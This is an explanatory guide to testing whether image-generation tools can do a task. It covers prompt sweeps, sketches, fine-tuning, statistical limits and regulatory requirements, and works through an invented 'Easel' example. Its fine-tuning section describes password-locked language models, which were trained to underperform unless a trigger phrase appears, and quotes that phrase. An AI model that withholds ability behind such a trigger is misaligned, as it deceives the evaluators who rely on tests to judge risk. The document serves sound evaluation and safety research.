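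If every prompt had the same 43% chance on every try, four images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 would include a match about 90% of the time. The image ImageReward chose from the four scored only 59%. Some prompts probably fail with nearly every seed, and ImageReward probably overlooks some correct images. DSearch, a more elaborate search, got a higher ImageReward score than best-of-four on this model but a lower human score, 51%, so a person still has to check the chosen image.

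Broad quality scores are even less suitable for choosing an image. One of the graders in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) averages accuracy with four other qualities, including originality and emotional resonance, so an image with ten beautiful chairs could score higher than a plain one with eleven. *Performance Plateaus in Inference-Time Scaling for Text-to-Image Diffusion Without External Models* (2025) does without an outside judge. It rates seeds by the generator's attention maps, which show how strongly each word affects each part of the picture, but reports that the gains level off.

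If more seeds still produce nothing, the tester can lower her upper limit on how often the prompts she used would succeed, but she learns nothing about whether a sketch would help.

### Correcting a picture over several turns

Many tools can edit a picture they have just made. If a picture has ten chairs and the prompt asked for more, the tester can type "add a chair in the gap on the left". A correct result shows that the tool can add a chair without spoiling the others, but the tester did the counting. She can also type "check the number of chairs and correct it", which leaves the counting to the tool. If only the first instruction works, the tool can make the correction but can't identify it on its own.

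Each editing turn is also another attempt. At a success rate of 5% per image, five fresh images have a 23% chance of including a correct one, so a series of five edits has to succeed more often than that before she can credit the editing. She should check every edited picture against all four conditions, because an edit that adds the missing chair may turn a second chair red.

*EPIC* automates this kind of correction. Its program records the result for each requirement separately and uses these records to choose between editing the faulty part and generating a new image. A single overall score wouldn't show which requirement failed. A tester can keep the same records by hand. If the number is wrong in every picture but the colour is always right, she knows to work on the number next.

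### Sketches, layouts and outside planners

A sketch can show that the generator is able to draw something it rarely or never draws from words, as Yue and Vance's starting grids did for exact counts. For the table, the tester could draw a large circle with eleven small circles around it and ask for a finished picture. A success would show that the generator can fit eleven separate chairs around a table, but not that it can turn the word "eleven" into a layout, because the sketch supplies the layout.

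She can test how much the sketch contributes by changing the number of circles in it. If she draws nine circles, leaves "exactly 11 chairs" in the prompt and gets nine chairs, the number comes from the sketch. She can also weaken the sketch in stages, replacing the circles with short marks on the table's edge and then leaving only the table. The weakest version that still works indicates what the words alone failed to convey. A photograph of a real table with eleven chairs is the least informative input, because the tool may only need to copy it and recolour one chair.

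If the sketch fails too, she should try one with three chairs. If the tool doesn't follow that sketch either, it may not use sketches reliably, so its failure with eleven chairs is weak evidence that the generator can't draw the scene. If three chairs work and eleven don't, the generator itself probably has trouble drawing the scene.

Whether a success with a sketch counts depends on the purpose of the screening. An illustrator may be happy to draw eleven circles. But someone who can supply a correct sketch for a technical diagram that could cause harm already has most of the information, and the tool mainly makes the drawing neater.

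A language model, rather than a person, can produce the layout. In *PointT2I* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2025), OpenAI's o1-preview converts a description of a human pose into three-dimensional coordinates for 17 joints. A program compares views of this stick figure from eight directions and keeps the one in which the points are most spread out. An image generator that accepts such points (GLIGEN or HumanSD) then draws the person. The language model also checks the joints against the description and revises any that don't fit, then checks the finished image and requests a new one if the pose is wrong.

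Lee and colleagues report accurate pictures of difficult poses, including yoga and acrobatics, whether the prompt names the pose or describes it. They explain that the generators can already draw a pose from points but can't work out the points from text. This reading is fair, but HumanSD's developers had fine-tuned a whole diffusion model to follow skeletons, so its success doesn't show that the original model could follow them. Lee and colleagues' system also combines a planner, a layout and repeated attempts, so a tester using it would have to switch these off one at a time to learn which mattered.

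A planner can also work through text alone, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it rewrote Hu and colleagues' hard prompts. To test the planner by itself, the tester can ask it for the coordinates of eleven chairs and have a script check that there are eleven and that none overlap. If the coordinates are right but the pictures are still wrong, a better planner is unlikely to help.

### What fine-tuning can show

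Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. It requires the model's weights or a training service from the developer, and takes hours rather than the seconds needed to try a prompt. It also changes the model, so if the fine-tuned version draws eleven chairs, the original may have had the ability in a form that prompts didn't reach, or the examples may have taught it.

The training method alone doesn't show whether training revealed a capability or created it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it would never have produced on its own. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful outputs, may only make existing behaviour more frequent. A tester therefore has to look at how many examples it took to change the model's behaviour and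 what those examples contained.

### Password-locked models

Researchers testing elicitation methods usually don't know whether a model has the ability they are looking for. If fine-tuning brings out nothing, the method may have failed or there may have been nothing to find. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by hiding known abilities in language models.

The researchers trained each model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Most of the prompts with weak answers contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that the model wouldn't learn to give strong answers in response to any odd sentence. The researchers then fine-tuned these models without the password and measured how much of the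 strong performance returned.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code and solving maths problems, one good demonstration often restored most of the locked ability. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a worked solution. Training on one group of maths topics also restored ability on the others. Abilities often returned even when each subject had its own password, though on MMLU this varied by subject.

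The method failed or fell short in three situations.

- When the models had to explain mistakes in code, training on reference explanations left a large gap. Training on explanations from the strong model almost closed it, so the locked model probably had the ability but couldn't imitate the reference answers well.
- Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, brought the locked models above Llama's own level but often left them far below their hidden level. More of these demonstrations didn't help.
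- Without demonstrations, the researchers let the model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64 and repeated this for 50 rounds. This restored most of the performance on code and on explaining mistakes. It did poorly on maths when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which was so bad at maths that there were few correct answers to learn from.

When every prompt in a sweep fails, the tester has the same problem as with the maths model. The tool has produced no correct pictures to train it on, so she needs pictures from elsewhere.

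These results make fine-tuning a strong test of whether a language model has a hidden ability, provided that the demonstrations are good. But the locks may have been unusually easy to remove because the researchers had trained the models to be good at exactly these tasks. In a toy experiment, small models that had learned the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that had acquired it by fine-tuning, although the number was still small. Fine-tuning on a few weak answers also slightly improved performance on two of the four main tasks, so a small gain doesn't prove that the demonstrations revealed a hidden ability. Fine-tuning separately on poor or irrelevant examples would show how much of the improvement comes from the training alone.

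### How much the examples had to provide

Before fine-tuning, a model with a hidden ability can produce the same results as a model that lacks it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes distinguishing the two by measuring how much information the model absorbs from its fine-tuning examples.

The loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. It is 1 bit if that probability is 50%, and 3 bits if it is 12.5%. The researchers record the loss on each new example just before the model trains on it. For n examples,

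excess description length = sum of the recorded losses − n × average test loss of the final model

The sum is the amount of information needed to encode the answers while the model was still learning. The second term is the amount needed to encode n new answers with the finished model. The difference estimates how much useful information the model gained from the examples.

In an invented example, two models start at 3 bits per answer and finish at 0.5 bits after 100 examples. The first stays at 3 bits for five examples and then drops to 0.5. Its losses add up to 62.5 bits, and subtracting 100 × 0.5 leaves 12.5 bits. The second improves steadily and averages 1.75 bits, so the same subtraction gives 175 − 50 = 125 bits. The second model needed ten times as much information to reach the same level, so it is more likely to have learned something new.

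*Bits That Count* applied this measure to language models of several families and sizes, on tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and a few bits in a single example were often enough. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

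*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the training differently, by changing only a few of the model's parameters. It reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original and the fully fine-tuned model, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. A change this small leaves little room to store a new skill, so a large gain suggests that the model already had most of what it needed. The paper presents this only as a possible way to tell elicitation from teaching.

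An early jump can also be misleading. Donoway and colleagues warn that a model may learn the expected answer format from the first few examples, which looks like a sudden gain in ability. With images, a few examples might teach the tool to show tables from above. The judge could then see all the chairs, so more pictures would pass even though the tool was no better at counting.

For the 11-chair table, the tester could fine-tune an open model on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and plot the success rate after each. The examples should show the right viewpoint and style but leave out the number eleven. If ten pictures of tables with four to nine chairs are enough to make the model draw eleven correctly, they can hardly have taught it that number. If it needs a thousand pictures of 11-chair tables and still fails at twelve, it has probably learned only one kind of picture. Fine-tuning seems more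 likely to have taught Yue and Vance's model something new than to have revealed an existing ability, because the model's counting improved only up to the most common number in its training set.

### Hidden abilities in image models

Password-lock experiments on image generators are hard to find. The nearest equivalent is *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024), a study of small diffusion models. The models were trained on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested on whether they could draw a small blue one. Their prompts were numbers for colour and size instead of sentences.

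At intervals during training, the researchers tried to get the missing picture in three ways. They gave the model the plain prompt, gave it an exaggerated prompt with the numbers for colour pushed further towards blue, and changed its internal signals directly by adding or subtracting the parts that represent a concept such as blue.

The exaggerated prompt and the internal change both worked consistently from about 6,000 training steps. The plain prompt reached nearly 100% accuracy only after about 8,000 steps, and in some of the five runs it never did. Before about 6,000 steps, none of the three methods worked. These earlier models serve as a control, because an internal change that simply supplied the answer should have worked on them too.

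Park and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained on photographs of faces. Even after two million training steps, a plain prompt couldn't produce women with hats, a combination missing from the training data. Changing the models' internal signals did produce such images, and the accuracy of this method had already risen at around 500,000 steps.

The experiments are good evidence that an image model can have an ability that plain prompts don't bring out. They don't show how common this is in large commercial tools, whose prompts are sentences and whose subjects are far more complicated than coloured circles. Outside testers can't change a commercial tool's internal signals, but they can exaggerate a prompt. That method worked in the experiments, which is a reason to include some forceful wordings in a sweep before trying anything more elaborate.

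### Fine-tuned models that still failed

Fine-tuning a model on relevant pictures doesn't always help. For LogicVal, Sam Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned the open models FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image on pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each caption gave the number of objects and at least one true statement about them, in the benchmark's wording. The pictures came in batches of about 2,000, and each batch took about four hours on one graphics processor. After fine-tuning, FLUX.1-dev succeeded in 3.1% of its images on prompts with a single constraint, and Qwen-Image in 1.7%.

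Some of these failures were due to bad drawing. People found deformed or unrecognisable objects in 14% of FLUX.1-dev's images and 51% of Qwen-Image's. Counting was a larger problem for FLUX.1-dev. When the total number of objects didn't have to be right, its success rate rose to 28% and Qwen-Image's rose to 14%.

A single example could restore an ability in the password-locked models, but here both models still failed almost every time after training on a large set of relevant examples. This fits a missing ability better than a hidden one. But the training used LoRA, a light method that adds a small set of trainable numbers to the model, and was meant to help the models produce this type of scene with the right vocabulary. The researchers chose the final versions by how well they removed noise from held-out pictures, which isn't the same as how well they followed a constraint. The test prompts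 also included a long description of the scene type that the training captions apparently lacked.

Sam Abraham and colleagues give no results for the two models before fine-tuning, so the training may have helped a little, done nothing or caused some of the deformed objects. A tester who fine-tunes a model should therefore run the same prompts before and after, along with an easy control such as a table with three chairs. If the control gets worse, the training has damaged the model, and its failures are weak evidence about what the original could do.

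### Choosing the next test

The pattern of results usually suggests what to try next.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| All variants fail alike, for example with about eight chairs whatever the number | The number doesn't control the layout, or all the variants share a weakness | Ask several people for new prompts, then try a sketch |
| All variants fail, but the number of chairs rises with the request | The tool follows the number loosely | Make more images from the closest prompts |
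| A few variants succeed | Those wordings work better, or they were lucky | Retest them with new seeds |
| Only refusals | A filter or safety training stopped the request, so the ability is untested | Try a harmless task with a similar structure, or ask the developer to test the generator |
| Success only with more reasoning or an outside planner | The generator can draw a layout that it can't plan | Check the plan separately from the picture |
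| Success only with a sketch | The generator can draw the scene, but words don't give it the layout | Change the number in the sketch, then weaken the sketch |
| Success after a few training examples | A hidden ability, or a newly learned format | Train on examples that leave out the target number |
| Success only after thousands of examples | Training probably taught the skill | Test numbers and objects that were not in the examples |
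| Failure even after fine-tuning | The ability is missing, or the training was poor | Compare with the original model and an easy control |

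## Writing the verdict and knowing when it expires

A tester whose prompts have all failed needs to report what she tested and how high the tool's success rate could still be. The verdict "the tool cannot draw a table with 11 chairs" is easy to quote, but it also covers prompts she never tried, inputs other than text, and every later version of the tool.

### A report on the 11-chair table

The report below is about an invented tool called Easel, and all its figures are invented too.

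| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Task | Draw a round table with exactly 11 chairs, one of them red |
| Criterion | One round table; exactly 11 chairs, all at the table; exactly one red; every chair separate and complete. Fixed before the first image |
| Usable rate | One image in ten |
| Tool | Easel 4.1 through its API, high quality, highest reasoning level |
| Dates | November 9–13, 2026 |
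| Prompts | 800 in English. 200 people each wrote one in each of the four styles, without seeing one another's |
| Images per prompt | 1 |
| Refusals and blocks | 14 requests. The other 786 returned an image |
| Judge | A program, then a person for every image it passed. In a trial, the program passed 40 of 50 correct pictures and 5 of 100 wrong ones |
| Result | No successes. The program passed 41 images and the person rejected them all. Nine of these had ten chairs and met every other condition |
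| Upper limit, 95% confidence | An average success rate of 0.48%, or 4.8% of prompts working one time in ten |
| Easy control | A table with three chairs, one of them red: 19 successes in 20 images |
| Further tests | A rewriting search with 200 images found nothing, though it solved 18 of 20 similar tasks. Requests for 8, 11, 14 and 17 chairs all gave about eight. A sketch with 11 circles gave 13 successes in 20 images |
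| Not tried | Other languages, editing over several turns, fine-tuning, prompts from user forums |

The verdict could then read:

> In November 2026, none of the 786 images that Easel 4.1 made from text prompts showed a round table with exactly 11 chairs, one of them red. We are 95% confident that, among English prompts that people like our writers would produce and the tool would accept, fewer than 5% work at least one time in ten. Easel can draw the scene when given a sketch.

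"The tool cannot do this" would be false here, because the sketch worked. "No prompt works" would also be too strong, because the limit is almost one working prompt in 20. For any one style, which has only about 196 images, the limit is almost one in five.

The 4.8% limit is a little uncertain. It assumes that the program recognises 80% of correct pictures, but that figure comes from a trial on 50 pictures, and the true rate could be as low as 67%, which would raise the limit to 5.7%. The four prompts from each writer may also resemble one another, which adds to the uncertainty. Both points belong in a note under the table.

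She should also attach some of the pictures. The EU's code of practice for the largest AI models calls for companies to provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any others that matter to the conclusion (artificialintelligenceact.eu). For Easel, that would mean five random images and the nine with ten chairs. If the task were harmful, she would show the prompts and pictures only to the developer and a trusted reviewer.

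### Whether a test can support a claim of inability

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on what an AI system can do but never an upper bound. A failure may only reflect the test method, and nobody has a principled way to tell whether a method got the best out of a system. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of software flaw) in one security benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

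Easel's success rate went from zero in 786 images to 13 in 20 when the tester added a sketch, and somebody may yet find a prompt that raises it as much. Fine-tuning wouldn't fully settle the question either, because a model may do a task better with an inhuman strategy than by imitating human demonstrations, as Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out.

Other researchers think a claim of inability can still be good enough to act on. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer might argue that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks because it lacks the skills. The argument proceeds in steps:

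1. Describe who might cause harm, how, and to what target.
2. Choose test tasks that stand in for the harmful ability, and set the scores that would cause concern.
3. Run the tests with enough elicitation for that kind of attacker.
4. Document the elicitation and have independent reviewers check it, along with records of individual runs.

At each step, the developer also lists "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly. An image tester could do the same by requiring exactly 11 chairs when ten would do, so a reviewer should check the criterion as well as the results.

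The second step is hard when testing an image tool. Suppose the tester uses the 11-chair table as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous diagram with 11 parts. Easel's failure to draw the table is evidence that it can't draw the diagram only if drawing 11 chairs and drawing 11 labelled parts depend on the same ability. The parts may be easier to draw, because the labels give each one a name and a place.

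Goemans and colleagues advise evaluators to keep improving their prompts, tools and training until avoidable failures disappear and more work brings little gain. This stopping rule doesn't work when the score is always zero, because more work appears to bring no gain from the start. The tester needs a measure that can change before the first success, such as the average number of chairs.

They also recommend conservative thresholds, so that even a model that performs somewhat better in real use than in the tests is not capable enough to cause harm. For the table, a conservative threshold might accept ten chairs. Easel met that threshold nine times, so the claim of inability fails under it, even though no image met the original criterion. This threshold seems too strict for a picture of furniture, but the same caution is reasonable for a dangerous diagram, because a user may be able to add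 one missing part by hand.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that no number of failures proves that every prompt fails. But their argument doesn't undermine the verdict on Easel, which is a statistical claim about a stated group of prompts, and they accept that test results can predict performance on other tasks from the same set. The verdict becomes disputable when someone uses it to decide against a safeguard, because that decision assumes that misusers won't find a much better method than the tester did. The template makes such assumptions visible but can't remove them, and it includes no evidence for its own assumption that it covers every important way to under-elicit a model.

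The two papers disagree less about misuse than their titles suggest. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle rule out misuse by being better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, but they think current evaluations are extremely likely to miss some. So in practice, what matters is how hard the tester tried compared with the people she is worried about.

### Matching the effort to the user

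A tester who tries less hard than real users will miss abilities that they find. If she tries much harder, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights are secret, she may report an ability that nobody outside the company could reach. If the weights are public, misusers can fine-tune the model too, so she has to include fine-tuning in her tests.

Goemans and colleagues also match elicitation effort to the attacker's skill, with limited elicitation for unskilled attackers and the best available methods for sophisticated ones. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably elicit more from a model than amateurs can, but perhaps not more than a government can.

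The verdict on Easel is weaker for users who try more prompts. If the average success rate is at the upper limit of 0.48%, someone who tries 20 different prompts has a 9% chance of at least one success, rising to 38% with 100 prompts and 99% with 1,000. The sweep is therefore fairly good evidence that an illustrator who gives up after 20 pictures will fail, but almost no evidence about whether a determined person with a script will. At OpenAI's example price of $0.0247 per image, 1,000 images would cost about $25.

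To bring the chance for 1,000 prompts below 5%, she would need about 73,000 failures, each from a different prompt. The images would cost about $1,800. The program would wrongly pass about 3,650 of them, and a person would need roughly 60 hours to check those. A company could easily afford this, but a volunteer might not. If she can't run enough tests to cover the likely effort, she should state the largest effort her result covers.

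A developer with fewer resources than an attacker can also compensate by giving its testers better access. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's approach, which relies partly on arguments from inability. Because a bad actor may put in much more effort than the company does, the company gives the attacking team extra advantages when it tests safeguards, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser filters. For an image tool, the developer could switch off the filters and let testers send prompts straight to the generator, bypassing the prompt rewriter.

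An outside tester usually has the same access as someone misusing the system. Goemans and colleagues define inability as a system being unable to do something even without safeguards. She can't claim that, because Easel's filter blocked 14 of her requests and she doesn't know what the generator would have drawn for them.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports research in which better elicitation improved models as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. An old model tested with a new elicitation method may therefore perform like a newer one.

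### What companies and the EU ask for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most detailed official requirements on elicitation. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. An appendix requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the abilities of likely misusers and the way people will use the model. Examples include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools and more computing time per answer. Signatories must also report to the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model. The Commission starts enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

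The code exempts the "lighter-touch" evaluations that companies run during development, such as automated tests, from the appendix's standards. The full assessment comes later, at least before the model goes on the market. This saves work, but if a careless early test finds nothing, the company has no reason to look harder in the meantime.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared eight companies' reports with the appendix. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their methods. Anthropic, for instance, reported rewriting prompts after studying failures in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI listed several techniques without saying which evaluations used them. The other five companies (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) are marked "Not Mentioned". They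 may still have used such methods, but readers can't tell how much a failure in their tests means.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the written safety policies of twelve companies. One criterion was whether a company gives reasons to think its elicitation effort matches that of potential attackers.

| Company | Score for justifying elicitation effort |
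|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | 75% |
| G42, Google DeepMind, Meta | 50% |
| Amazon | 25% |
| Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | 0% |

Companies differ in how well they justify their effort. Three do fairly well, while five offer no justification. The independent review that Goemans and colleagues call for is weak everywhere, since no company scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet its evaluation methods. All these scores are based on written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

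NAAIMES (2026), a general best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, includes elicitation experiments among the steps for running an automated evaluation.

Hardly any of this addresses image tools directly. The relevant chapter of the code covers only general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm, and the European Commission says this concerns a limited number of providers. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model restricted to images may count as general-purpose if it is flexible enough, but the chapter would apply only if the model also posed systemic risk. The eight models in the Future of Life Institute's comparison are language models or chatbots, and the template from Goemans and colleagues is about cyberattacks.

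Company policies can cover image tools, and OpenAI has already applied its own by judging its image models against its threshold for high capability in biology. But none of these documents specifies how many prompts a tester should try on an image generator. Testers can follow the documents' general standard, which is to match the effort a misuser would make and report the method, and work out the number of prompts themselves.

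### When the verdict expires

A verdict describes one tool during one period. The code again offers a useful model, because it lists events that oblige a company to update its report. They include further training, new tools, more computing time, a new use of the model, a serious incident, and better evaluation methods. For an image tool, the list might look like this:

| Event | What happens to the verdict | What to do |
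|---|---|---|
| New model version | It no longer describes the current tool | Run the small sweep below, then a full one before making any new claim |
| Change to the prompt rewriter | The same prompts may now reach the generator as different text | Compare old and new revised prompts, then run the small sweep |
| New input type, such as sketches or video | The result for text stands, but any claim about all inputs lapses | Test the new input separately |
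| Published working prompt | "No prompt works" is false if the prompt succeeds | Try it the same day, on 50 images |
| Lower prices or higher usage limits | The limits stand, but users can now make more attempts | Recalculate what the sweep covers |
| Looser filter | The tool accepts prompts that it used to block | Resend the blocked requests |

A drop in price is easy to overlook because the tool itself hasn't changed. Companies overlook such changes too. Stelling and colleagues scored ten of the twelve companies at 10% or less for monitoring outside changes in risk, such as the falling cost of elicitation.

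A change to the rewriter is the hardest to notice, since the developer may not announce it and the version number may stay the same. If the tool returns its revised prompts, the tester can send the same ten prompts five times each and count how many of the 50 revised texts still say "exactly 11 chairs". A fall from 48 to 20 would be a clear sign of a change. Different wording alone is not a clear sign, because a rewriter can produce different text on every run. If the tool hides the revised prompts, the tester can only look for changes in the images.

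The code also requires companies to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. An outside tester doesn't know whether the model has changed, so she can't rely on that exception and should treat six months as the longest a verdict can last without a new full sweep.

### A small sweep to repeat

Between full sweeps, she can repeat a smaller one with fixed prompts. For Easel, she might choose 60 prompts: 40 at random from the original 800, the nine that produced ten chairs, and 11 from the rewriting search. She adds ten requests for the easy table with three chairs.

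She needs new baseline images from these prompts as soon as she finishes the verdict. The old images would set the baseline too high, because she picked nine of the prompts for results that were partly luck.

The rule for Easel could be:

1. Run the sweep once a month, and also after any event in the table that calls for it. Keep the settings the same unless the developer has removed one.
2. If fewer than eight of the ten easy tables succeed, look for a fault in the procedure before interpreting the other images.
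3. If a person confirms even one table with 11 chairs, withdraw any claim that no prompt works, and test that prompt on 50 new images.
4. If the average number of chairs is more than half a chair above the baseline, repeat the full sweep with new prompts.
5. If none of this happens and the version is the same, extend the verdict by a month, but never beyond six months from the last full sweep.

The average in the fourth step can show improvement before any image succeeds. If the number of chairs typically varies by about one from image to image (another invented figure), chance alone would raise the average of 60 images by more than half a chair only about three times in a thousand.

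Successes are a cruder signal. If an update raised the success rate on these prompts to 5%, one run would have a 91% chance of catching at least one success, allowing for the program's mistakes. At 1%, the chance would be 38%, so a month in which the run catches none is weak evidence against a small improvement.

At $0.0247 per image, each run costs less than $2, and a person can judge the images in just over an hour. She shouldn't add the monthly failures to the original 786 when she calculates the limit on working prompts, because they all come from the same 60 prompts.
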